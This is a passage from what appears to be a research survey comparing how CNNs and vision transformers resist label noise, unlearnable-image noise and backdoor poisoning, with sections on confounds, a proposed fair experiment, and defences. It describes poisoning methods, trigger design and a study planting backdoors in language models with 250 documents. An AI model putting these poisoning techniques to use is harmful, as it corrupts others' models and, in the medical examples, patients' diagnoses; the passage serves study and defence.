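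The gap on the tissue images may not come from architecture. Khanal and colleagues trained ResNet18 with a different optimiser from the ViTs, a much higher learning rate and twice the batch size, which can all affect how quickly a network memorises. They also compared the models' accuracies rather than how far each model fell from its own clean accuracy. ViTs trained from scratch tend to be less accurate anyway, although that alone wouldn't explain a gap that became statistically significant at high noise.

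Model size seemed to affect vulnerability among the ViTs. On the tissue images, ViT-Base's accuracy at the end of training was well below its peak, and Khanal and colleagues suspect that its larger number of parameters made it more prone to memorising the wrong labels.

They then pretrained the ViTs on the same images by hiding 60% or 75% of each image and training the network to reconstruct the missing parts. This step uses no labels, so flipped labels can't affect it. Pretraining improved accuracy on both datasets, most clearly on the tissue images at high noise, though ViT-Base still memorised wrong labels later.

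The same pretraining affected how much ViTs gained from Co-teaching, a method in which two networks train together and each selects the images with the lowest loss for the other. The method relies on mislabelled images having a high loss early in training, before the networks memorise them. ViTs trained from scratch gained little, but pretrained ones improved significantly. ResNet18 received no such pretraining, so these results can't show that a pretrained ViT tolerates wrong labels better than a pretrained CNN.

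Comparisons like this are very rare. Khanal and colleagues knew of no earlier one in medical imaging, and a year later *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025) claimed that nobody had studied how transformers respond to label noise. Its small preliminary experiment found a transformer more resilient than a simple three-layer network, but that network had no convolution, so the result does not compare transformers with CNNs. The direct evidence on flipped labels therefore comes from one study, which tested one CNN and two ViTs with random flips only.

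### How unlearnable images work

Researchers developed unlearnable images mainly as a privacy tool, so that people could publish photographs that are useless for training. The same method works as an attack. One common version, error-minimising noise (EMN), chooses a small change $\delta_i$ for every training image while also training a stand-in model:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

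The limit $\varepsilon$ on this noise is usually 8 of 255 brightness levels. The noise lowers the loss, whereas an adversarial example raises it. If the noise on dog images lets the model predict "dog" with 99% probability, the loss is about 0.01 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the model learns little about what a dog looks like. At test time the noise is absent, and the model's predictions are no better than chance.

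Another version adds noise that resembles a different class. If every dog image contains cat-like noise but keeps the label "dog", the network learns to predict "dog" from cat features and misclassifies real cats. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) found that this often lowers accuracy below that of random guessing.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared nine such attacks under common conditions in *APBench*. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.32% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 20.78% when every training image was poisoned with EMN, to 14.69% when a single pixel was changed in each image, and to 6.27% when the images were poisoned with noise resembling another class.

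EMN made with ResNet-18 also reduced the accuracy of four other CNNs to between 13.60% and 15.62%. The 2023 *APBench* preprint tested no transformers. The benchmark's code page now lists ViT-small and CaiT-small among the supported models but gives no accuracies for them.

### CNNs and a ViT on unlearnable images

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four CNNs and a ViT. In each test, the noise was made with the same architecture that was then trained. FUSE is also the name of their own method, which spreads the noise over all image frequencies. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. SVHN contains photographed house-number digits and also has ten classes.

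| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, EMN | CIFAR-10, FUSE | SVHN, clean | SVHN, EMN | SVHN, FUSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 94.66 | 16.42 | 9.41 | 96.05 | 9.05 | 8.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.37 | 11.83 | 9.54 | 96.25 | 8.94 | 7.60 |
| VGG-11 | 95.29 | 29.39 | 10.17 | 95.29 | 23.44 | 9.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.12 | 14.71 | 10.09 | 96.36 | 9.10 | 10.21 |
| ViT | 72.34 | 29.68 | 10.07 | 95.81 | 10.32 | 6.55 |

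On CIFAR-10, EMN cost the ViT 43 points and ResNet-18 78 points, which might make the ViT look far more robust. But the ViT started at only 72.34%, so it had less to lose. Its poisoned accuracy was almost the same as VGG-11's. (VGG-11's clean accuracy is identical on both datasets, which may be a copying error.)

SVHN allows a fairer comparison because the ViT's clean accuracy is close to that of the CNNs. EMN reduced the ViT's accuracy on SVHN to 10.32%, which is close to the accuracy of the two ResNets and DenseNet-121 and well below that of VGG-11. FUSE reduced all five models to near-chance accuracy on both datasets. These results don't suggest that self-attention protects a model from unlearnable images.

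Cai and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the poisoned images before training. On images poisoned with TUE, a method meant to work on both labelled and unlabelled training, this raised the ViT's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 15.29% to 60.58%, close to the 66.16% it reached on clean images with the same filtering. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 10.03% to 52.16%. A ViT can therefore learn a shortcut that lies mostly in high frequencies, even though studies of adversarial examples suggest that ViTs are less sensitive to high frequencies. The experiment doesn't measure which architecture learns such shortcuts more readily.

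### Noise made with a CNN and used on a ViT

An attacker may not know which architecture the victim will train. Cai and colleagues generated noise with ResNet-18 and trained other models on images containing it. The table gives these models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. GUE and PUE are two other methods for making unlearnable images.

| Victim's model | EMN | TUE | GUE | PUE | FUSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
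| ResNet-50 | 17.90 | 13.41 | 12.97 | 12.57 | 11.39 |
| VGG-11 | 29.30 | 26.29 | 13.72 | 27.71 | 11.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.60 | 17.39 | 13.71 | 14.04 | 11.95 |
| ConvNeXt | 15.39 | 15.35 | 23.66 | 13.06 | 10.06 |
| ViT | 24.37 | 26.29 | 16.77 | 20.07 | 10.87 |
| Swin-T | 24.22 | 49.79 | 18.64 | 34.23 | 15.52 |

Noise made with a CNN clearly works on a ViT. The ViT's accuracy averaged 19.7% over the five methods, slightly below VGG-11's 21.7%. With EMN, the ViT's accuracy was lower when the noise was made with ResNet-18 (24.37%) than when it was made with a ViT (29.68%). Swin-T resisted TUE and PUE better than any other model, but the table doesn't list its clean accuracy, and the plain ViT didn't share this resistance.

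Starting from pretrained weights changes the results much more. In *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained on EMN images reached 16.42% accuracy from scratch and 61.82% when pretrained on ImageNet. With TUE, accuracy rose from 10.67% to 82.72%, close to the 84.10% the pretrained model reached on clean training data. Replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, steadily removed the protection that pretraining gave. As with a trigger, the noise offers less of a shortcut when the network already has useful features.

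Li and colleagues also tested pretrained Tiny-ViT, Swin-T and ViT-B/16 against noise made with ResNet-18, and found that they resisted it better than the pretrained CNNs did. With TUE, transformer accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90%. Li and colleagues attribute this resistance to richer knowledge from pretraining rather than to self-attention. A result from Cai and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. A CNN taken from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, scored 90.19% after fine-tuning on EMN images and 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean ones. However, they updated only its last layers, which also limits how much the noise can change the model.

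Pretraining isn't complete protection either. Li and colleagues designed a method called BAIT to overcome it, and it reduced the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%.

These two studies share several authors, and each was written mainly to promote a new attack, so they aren't independent tests of architecture. Other recent work still leaves out transformers. For example, *DiffUE* (2026) generated noise with ResNet-18 and tested its transfer only to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

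### How much of the dataset the attacker must alter

Most unlearnable-image attacks need control of nearly the whole training set, because a network can learn the real classes from any images left unpoisoned. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 75.6% with 95% of the images poisoned, 82.2% with 90% and 87.6% with 80%. In tests on ResNet-18, Qin and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared at low poison rates.

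Mixing in clean data does not always neutralise these attacks. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents a method that still works when 20% of the data is clean, a share commonly believed to be enough to stop them. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on a clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding unlearnable images reduced this to 69.68%. A hospital that mixes data from several sources therefore can't assume that its own clean scans will neutralise poisoned data.

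### When a test reveals the damage

Anyone with a trusted test set would notice accuracy falling from 94% to 20%, whereas a backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. *PoisHygiene* (2020) therefore sets aside availability attacks and treats detecting them as a minor problem. Even modest damage can be visible. With 1,000 test images and 92% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a five-point fall is unlikely to be chance.

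Damage to a rare class is harder to see. Suppose 20 of those 1,000 images show a rare disease, and poisoning reduces the number the model gets right from 18 to 6. Accuracy on that disease falls from 90% to 30%, but overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. Balanced accuracy, which Khanal and colleagues used, averages the accuracy of each class and would fall much more. It is still imprecise when a class has only 20 test images.

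Balanced accuracy can also miss damage to a small group of patients within a class. Suppose the test set has 400 pneumonia cases, 40 of them in children, and the model originally detects 90% of cases in both children and adults. If poisoning makes it miss 20 more of the children's cases, its detection rate falls to 40% in children but only to 85% overall. To catch this, the tester has to know which images belong to children and score them separately. Khanal and colleagues flipped labels uniformly at random, so their comparison can't show whether CNNs and ViTs differ under an attack on one group.

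The test set may also come from the same corrupted source. Random label errors in the test set mostly make the damage harder to measure rather than hiding it. With two classes and 20% of the test labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 92% scores 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 75.2%. Such labels can still help to choose between versions of a model. In Ma and colleagues' test with 50% random flips, using a mislabelled validation set to choose the epoch gave a true accuracy of 92.99%, close to the best possible 93.82%.

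Systematic errors are more dangerous. If someone has relabelled children's pneumonias as "normal" in both the training and test data, a model that misses every one of them is scored as correct on those images. Unlearnable noise can have a similar effect if the test images carry the same class patterns as the training images, because the shortcut then works on them too. While Li and colleagues were developing their noise, the stand-in model's accuracy kept rising on noisy images as it fell towards chance on the clean originals.

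Independent labels avoid this problem. In DRTiD, one of the eye-disease datasets that Ma and colleagues used, community health workers labelled the training images and experts agreed on the labels for the test images. But DRTiD has only 1,100 test images for five grades of disease, so a moderate loss of accuracy on the rarest grade could be difficult to detect.

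## Separating the effect of architecture from pretraining, training settings and the amount of poison

Few of the experiments described so far changed only the architecture. The ViT often had more pretraining than the CNN, a different optimiser, stronger data augmentation or several times as many parameters. Any of these could produce a gap in attack success rate (ASR). In research on adversarial examples, an apparent advantage of transformers shrank once researchers matched the two architectures' training.

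### The precedent from adversarial examples

In 2021, several groups reported that ViTs resisted adversarial examples better than CNNs. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, changed each pixel by at most 0.3 of 255 brightness levels. ResNet-50 then misclassified 86.3% of the images, and ViT-L/16, a large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, misclassified 60.1%. The same ViT architecture trained only on the smaller ImageNet-1K misclassified 77.0%. About 10 of the 17 percentage points between the two ViTs are mistakes that the ImageNet-1K model also made on unaltered images, which this measure counts as successful attacks. Benz and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly rule out influences other than architecture with publicly available models.

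Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove such influences. They compared two models of similar size, ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and DeiT-S (22 million), and trained both for 100 epochs. Their accuracy on clean ImageNet images was almost equal, at 76.9% and 76.8%. The table gives their accuracy under attack, in per cent, before and after one change to the ResNet.

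| Attack on the trained model | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after one change | DeiT-S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Textured patches pasted on the image | 19.7 | 49.1 (CutMix added) | 47.7 |
| Small changes to all pixels, after adversarial training | 32.26 | 40.27 (GELU added) | 40.32 |

The initial 28-point gap came from data augmentation, the random changes engineers make to training images. DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, so its training images included partly covered objects. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it slightly outperformed DeiT-S.

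The second gap closed when Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with GELU, a smoother function that transformers use. This changes the network's design but does not involve attention.

Transformers did keep one advantage, on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. DeiT-S scored 12.2% and the best-trained ResNet-50 scored 6.3%, a difference Bai and colleagues credited to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) weakened that explanation. Its CNNs had no attention but used three other features of transformer design: cutting the input into squares, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They matched or beat transformers on unfamiliar kinds of images.

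These results show how easily a difference in training or in a minor component can be mistaken for an effect of attention, though the results themselves don't carry over to poisoning.

### What usually changes along with the architecture

The nearest equivalent for poisoning, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), covers only CNNs. It rebuilds four clean-label attacks in roughly their original settings and then changes parts of the set-up, with 100 trials per setting on randomly chosen images and classes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

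| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation and normalisation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation and normalisation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

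(For Convex Polytope with SGD, the article's main text gives 19% instead of 12%.)

**Augmentation.** ViTs usually train with Mixup, CutMix and other strong augmentations, while older CNN recipes use only flips and crops. This difference probably makes ViTs look more resistant than they are, especially to small triggers and precisely calculated pixel changes. In the hidden-trigger test, the original set-up already used normalisation and SGD, so flips and crops alone caused the fall from 69% to 11%. Peery's small test of Mixup and CutMix on a ViT also suggests that augmentation weakens poisoning.

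**Optimiser.** The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. CNNs often train with SGD, which applies one learning rate to all parameters, and ViTs with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each one. This difference could bias a comparison between them, in a direction that is hard to predict. In the table, switching from Adam to SGD and changing the learning-rate schedule reduced the success of the Convex Polytope attack from 37% to 12%. The success of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, which could be chance.

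**Pretraining.** A network that already has useful features gains less from learning a shortcut, so a ViT with more pretraining should look more resistant when all its layers train on the poison. Li and colleagues found this effect with unlearnable images when they varied only the pretraining of a ResNet-18. For attacks that work through the features, pretraining may help the attacker. In the bottom row of the table, Convex Polytope succeeded every time, and feature collision and the hidden trigger did slightly better than in the row above. Those two seem to do much worse there than in their original settings, but most of that drop comes from the switch to ResNet-18.

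Freezing the victim's encoder can bias a comparison of architectures in either direction. It preserves the feature matches that a clean-label attacker created, but it prevents the encoder from learning a new trigger. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of trials on a frozen ResNet-18 and 3% on one trained from scratch. Both used 1% poison, but the size of the training set differed too. Training all the layers also narrowed the gap that Subramanya and colleagues found between a ViT and the attention-free ResMLP under the BadNets attack.

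**Parameter count.** Bai and colleagues criticised earlier work for comparing ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with 86 million. A similar mismatch in backdoor studies could make ViTs look more vulnerable. Of the three ViTs that Zhu and colleagues tested at a 1% poisoning rate, only the largest learned the trigger.

**Image resolution.** An 8-by-8-pixel trigger covers 6.25% of a 32-by-32 image but only 0.13% of a 224-by-224 one, so the same trigger is much less prominent for a ViT trained on large images than for a CNN trained on small ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the trigger's size on 32-by-32 images, and the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time at 3 by 3 pixels, 33% at 5 by 5 and 69% at 8 by 8. Enlarging the image after adding the trigger keeps the trigger's share of the area the same but changes how many tokens it touches. None of the comparisons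 of CNNs and ViTs described so far varied resolution alone.

Matching these conditions takes more than giving both networks the same training recipe, because a recipe that suits one architecture can handicap the other. In Bai and colleagues' adversarial training, AdamW made ResNet-50's training collapse, and the usual CNN recipe lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points. The best solution is to train each architecture with both recipes where possible, so that the recipe's effect can be separated from the architecture's.

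### ConvNeXt as a control

A ResNet and a ViT differ in so many parts that even matched training can't isolate the effect of attention. ConvNeXt is a closer comparison to a ViT because it is a CNN with many of a transformer's features besides attention, including the three that Wang and colleagues tested. It also uses GELU, and researchers can train it with the same optimiser and augmentation as a transformer.

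Suppose a researcher trains a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a ViT on the same poisoned data, with the same trigger and training settings. If only the ViT behaves differently, attention is a plausible cause. If the ConvNeXt behaves like the ViT, the cause is more likely to be something those two share, such as cutting the image into square patches. Swin would be a useful fourth model because it differs from ConvNeXt mainly in using attention rather than filters. Both process the image in stages and mix information locally.

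A control is especially important because CNNs already differ widely in vulnerability. Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated Witches' Brew poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained three CNNs from scratch on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials on another ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 (a small CNN designed for phones) and 8% on VGG11. If it had succeeded in 15% of trials on a ViT, the ViT would have looked far more resistant than ResNet-18 but still been well within the range for CNNs. The attack was also fitted to a ResNet, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely each victim resembled the attacker's model.

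Wu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt and a ViT for BackdoorBench, but the two probably differ in pretraining, so comparing them can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

### Poison count and poison rate

A fair comparison also has to give each network the same amount of poison. Most papers on images report the poison rate, which is the share of training images that are poisoned, but the number of poisoned images may matter more.

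The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

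Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. Two other experiments make this explanation less likely. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. They then fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the ASR still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

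Repetition could strengthen this argument for images. Language models typically train on most documents about once in pretraining, but image classifiers train on the same images for several epochs. If a hospital fine-tunes for 3 to 5 epochs, 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total, regardless of the number of clean images.

However, extra epochs repeat the clean images as often as the poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 images, 250 poisoned images make up 2.5% of the images used in training, whether the model trains for one epoch or five. In a set of a million, they make up 0.025%, and their share of the total gradient shrinks accordingly. Wu and colleagues similarly observed that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, each poisoned image still produced a large gradient, but together the poisoned images had too little weight to dominate the updates.

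A simple model shows how both arguments can be right. Let $s$ be the strength of the backdoor rule, $r$ the poison rate, and $a$ the push that a batch made up entirely of poison would give. Assume that other training erases a small fraction $\lambda$ of the rule at every step:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,s_t + a\,r \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad s_T = a\,r\;\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^T}{\lambda}$$

If $P$ of the $N$ training images are poisoned, the poisoning rate is $r = P/N$. Training for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ images takes $T = EN/B$ steps. If almost nothing is erased, $s_T$ is close to $arT = aEP/B$. $N$ cancels out, so for fixed $a$ and $B$, $s_T$ depends only on the number of poisoned images and the number of epochs. If training is long enough for erasure to balance the push, $s_T$ is close to $ar/\lambda$, which depends only on the poisoning rate for fixed $a$ and $\lambda$.

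With 250 poisons, 5 epochs, batches of 100 and no erasure, the rule reaches a strength of $12.5a$ in both the set of 10,000 and the set of a million. If each step erases 0.01% of the rule, it reaches $12.2a$ in the smaller set but only $2.5a$ in the larger one. Real training is less regular, since the push weakens once the network has learned the trigger. Still, the model gives a reason to check how quickly clean training weakens a backdoor. This happened slowly in Souly and colleagues' language models, which fits their finding that the number of poisons mattered most.

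For image classifiers, the evidence is mixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and the size of the training set in separate experiments on a frozen ResNet-18. Together, the results separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the training set. The last two columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Poison rate | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
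|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 2,500 | 1% | 22 | 33 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 93 | 49 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 14 | 2 |

The success of feature collision fell from 93% to 14% when the training set was ten times larger but still contained 250 poisons. The benchmark trains for 40 epochs, so the network saw poisons 10,000 times in both cases. The number of poisons therefore isn't enough to predict this attack's success. Convex Polytope's success fell from 33% to 2% while the poisoning rate stayed at 1%, so the rate isn't enough to predict the result of that attack.

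The label-consistent backdoor gave quite different results when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a CNN from scratch, again with 1% poison throughout. It succeeded in about 4% of trials with 100 poisons among 10,000 images, 30% with 300 among 30,000, and 92% with 500 among 50,000. Success rose sharply with the number of poisons even though the rate stayed the same, but the larger datasets also meant more training steps and a better model.

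The contrast probably arises because clean data counteracts attacks on single images more than it counteracts backdoors. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope are designed to change the label a model gives one particular image, and each additional clean image of that object's true class makes this harder. Clean images don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they provide little direct evidence against linking the trigger to the attacker's label. Souly and colleagues also used a trigger, so their result may carry over to image backdoors better than to attacks on single images. But even with a trigger, a large number of poisoned images doesn't guarantee success, as Zhu and colleagues' two smaller ViTs failed to learn one from about 12,800 poisoned images.

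A limited search found no image study after 2021 that varied the number of poisoned images and the poisoning rate separately, and none from any year that did so for both a CNN and a ViT. It is therefore unknown whether a backdoor weakens at different speeds in the two architectures.

### Poison inherited from a pretrained encoder

These counts refer to the victim's own training set. A model can have a backdoor even when that set is clean, if the data used to pretrain its encoder was poisoned.

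Contrastive learning is one common way of pretraining on images with captions from the web. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. The data has no class labels to check. If enough varied images with the same trigger have captions about one class, the image encoder learns to place any image with that trigger near captions about that class.

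Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a working backdoor by poisoning 300 of the 3 million examples in the Conceptual Captions dataset, or 0.01%. They needed only about three poisoned examples to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

The backdoor can then pass into a new classifier. Suppose an encoder has one feature for cloudy lungs and one for clear lungs. A pneumonia X-ray has features (5, 0) and a normal one (0, 5), but the trigger moves the pneumonia X-ray to (0.5, 4.5). If a hospital freezes this encoder and trains a new last layer on its own clean images, that layer will learn to classify features near (0, 5) as normal. The model will therefore miss the pneumonia in the X-ray with the trigger, even though none of the hospital's training images were poisoned.

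An attacker who poisons general web images may not know which classes the hospital will use. If the trigger moves every image towards "dog", the X-rays with the trigger may all end up in one part of the feature space, but the hospital's last layer determines which diagnosis they receive. The attacker then has less control over the diagnosis, though the attack could still do harm.

Fine-tuning all the layers may weaken a backdoor inherited from pretraining, while freezing the encoder leaves it in place. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they inserted into language models during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but they cite work in which backdoors in larger models did.

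Whether the encoder is already poisoned can therefore matter more than its architecture. If the encoder is clean, the choice between a CNN and a ViT might change how many poisoned images an attacker has to get into the hospital's data, but if it is already poisoned, the attacker may not need to add any. A poisoned encoder can also ruin an experiment. If a researcher downloads a ViT from one source and a CNN from another, and one of them already has a backdoor, the difference in their vulnerability will look like an effect of architecture.

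### A fair test

A fair test would start with ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-tiny, Swin-T and DeiT-S, which each have about 22 to 29 million parameters. The researchers would pretrain all four on the same trusted images and fine-tune every layer at the same resolution. They would train each network with both a CNN recipe and a transformer recipe. Within each comparison, all the networks would see the same poisoned images, with a fixed trigger that was not optimised on any of them. The researchers should test the trigger both aligned with the token grid and offset from it, since alignment alone can change a ViT's ASR by several points.

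The number of poisoned images should range from too few to work to enough for nearly certain success, for example 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. The most useful result is the number at which the ASR reaches 50%, because it can distinguish networks that have similar ASRs near 100%. Repeating the middle counts with several times as much clean data would separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the training data.

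Each poisoned model also needs an unpoisoned control trained the same way. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models trained without poison for patterns that act as triggers, and found at least one in every model. A pattern covering 0.9% of the image made a VGG16 classify 93.82% of ImageNet's validation images as one class. Tao and colleagues had to search for these patterns, so an ordinary white square is much less likely to work on a clean model. The tester can measure how often the square works on the control and subtract that rate from the poisoned model's ASR.

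The number of class pairs matters more than the number of test images. Suppose a study uses ten pairs of a source class and an attacker's class, and tests 50 images for each. If the 500 images were independent and the ASR was 60%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. But the 50 images of a pair all go through the same poisoned model, with the same two classes and the same set of poisons. If that attack happened to work well, it worked well for most of them. With a standard deviation of 20 points between pairs, which is within the range of Subramanya and colleagues' results, the standard error of the average is $20/\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$ points.

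The 500 images give a standard error of 6.3 points, the same as about 60 independent images would. If each attack either worked on all 50 of its images or failed on all of them, the 500 would be only as informative as ten independent images. Most of the variation is between pairs, so testing thousands of images per pair would only reduce the standard error to about 5.9 points, while using 20 pairs would reduce it to 4.5.

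Testing every network on the same pairs lets the analysis use the difference within each pair. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study needs about 32 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and about 126 for a gap of 5. Repeating each pair with several random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the starting weights and the order of the images, but extra seeds can't replace extra pairs.

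Testing four networks with two recipes, five poison counts and 32 pairs would take 1,280 training runs, or 3,840 with three seeds each. A first version would therefore have to use small images and short fine-tuning runs. It would also cover only two networks from each family, so a consistent gap between the families would still need checking on other CNNs and ViTs.

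## Detecting and blocking backdoors in each architecture

Even if a CNN and a ViT learned a trigger equally readily, one might be easier to protect. Two groups have built defences that exploit how a ViT processes an image, and both report that these work better on ViTs than on CNNs. Most older defences, which researchers designed for CNNs, seem to work better on CNNs.

### Covering the region that a heatmap marks

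A heatmap scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. In a backdoored model, the trigger overrides the rest of the image, so a good heatmap should score the trigger's region highest. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* uses this idea in a defence that runs on every image the model receives.

Suppose a model classifies a picture of a mountain bike containing a trigger as "iPod". The defender computes a heatmap for "iPod", finds its highest point and covers the area around it with a black square. The model then classifies the covered image, and the defender uses this second prediction as the final one. If the square hid the trigger, the prediction should change back to "mountain bike". Each image needs two passes through the model, which doubles the running time.

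For ViTs, the researchers used a heatmap method called GradRollout. It multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of the class score and averages the results over the heads, so a token stands out if the model attends to it and that attention raises the score for "iPod". CNNs have no attention weights, so for the main test on them the researchers used Grad-CAM, which applies gradients to the feature maps of a convolutional layer.

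The test used the hidden-trigger backdoors described earlier, with frozen encoders and a 30-by-30-pixel trigger. ASR and clean accuracy are in per cent. The last column is the area shared by the black square and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap with trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
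| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 | 0.66 |

The defence prevented most of the attack's success on ViT-Base and CaiT but did not help the two ResNets. This difference is much more consistent than the differences in how well the attack itself worked. On ViT-Base, the attack success rate fell for all ten class pairs. On ResNet50, it fell for two, stayed the same for one and rose for seven.

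Covering the wrong region can help the attacker. For the mountain-bike pair, the defence lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38% and raised the ASR from 42% to 62%. The black square probably hid part of the bike and left the trigger visible, so the image contained less evidence for the correct class.

The defence also raised the share of attacked images that the model classified correctly, from 21.4% to 66% on ViT-Base and from 5.8% to 56.8% on CaiT.

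The drop in clean accuracy doesn't split by architecture family. ViT-Base lost 2.1 points, but CaiT lost 11.1, slightly more than the convolutional ResNet50's 10.4. The researchers reduced the loss on ViT-Base by also covering the most influential region during training. With the defence running, this raised accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes from 73.2% to 76.4% and lowered the ASR further, to 12.6%.

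The black square was the same size as the trigger, so the defender has to know roughly how big the trigger is. When the researchers varied the square from 10 to 70 pixels across, the defence worked best at 30 but still lowered the ASR at almost every other size. Blended triggers are harder to block because a small square can't hide them.

The researchers tried three heatmap methods on ResNet18, all of which left the attack success rate between 42.2% and 43.2%. They concluded that the architecture prevents CNNs from locating the trigger. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because every encoder was frozen and so no convolutional layer had learned the trigger. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier defence, Februus (2020), that uses Grad-CAM to find a trigger and then fills in the region with a generative network. Februus targets BadNets, where the network trains on the visible trigger,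 and a CNN's heatmap may be more useful there.

PatchConv also complicates the conclusion because it is mostly a convolutional network, yet the defence cut its ASR by more than half. Its single attention block may therefore be enough to produce a useful heatmap.

Heatmap blocking might also miss some patch triggers in a ViT, such as Yuan and colleagues' misaligned square, which worked without attracting much attention. Because GradRollout also uses gradients, it could find that square where plain attention maps do not.

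### Removing and shuffling squares of the image

Doan and colleagues test how stable a prediction is instead of using heatmaps. Their two operations, PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, divide the image into a grid of squares. ("Patch" here means one of these squares, not a trigger.) PatchDrop removes some squares at random, and PatchShuffle keeps them all but rearranges them.

PatchDrop is for patch triggers. Suppose the grid is 8 by 8, the trigger lies inside one of the 64 squares, and each trial removes six squares. The trigger disappears in about 9% of trials, and the prediction then changes from the attacker's class to another class. Over 20 trials, the chance of at least one such change is about 86%. No single square decides the prediction for a clean image, so that prediction should rarely change.

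PatchShuffle is meant to detect blended triggers, which survive when PatchDrop removes a few squares of an image. Rearranging the squares destroys the shape of a truck, so a ViT's prediction for a clean image of a truck usually changes. A blended trigger often still works in pieces, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. PatchShuffle therefore flags images whose predictions change too rarely.

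The defender applies both operations to each image many times and counts the changes:

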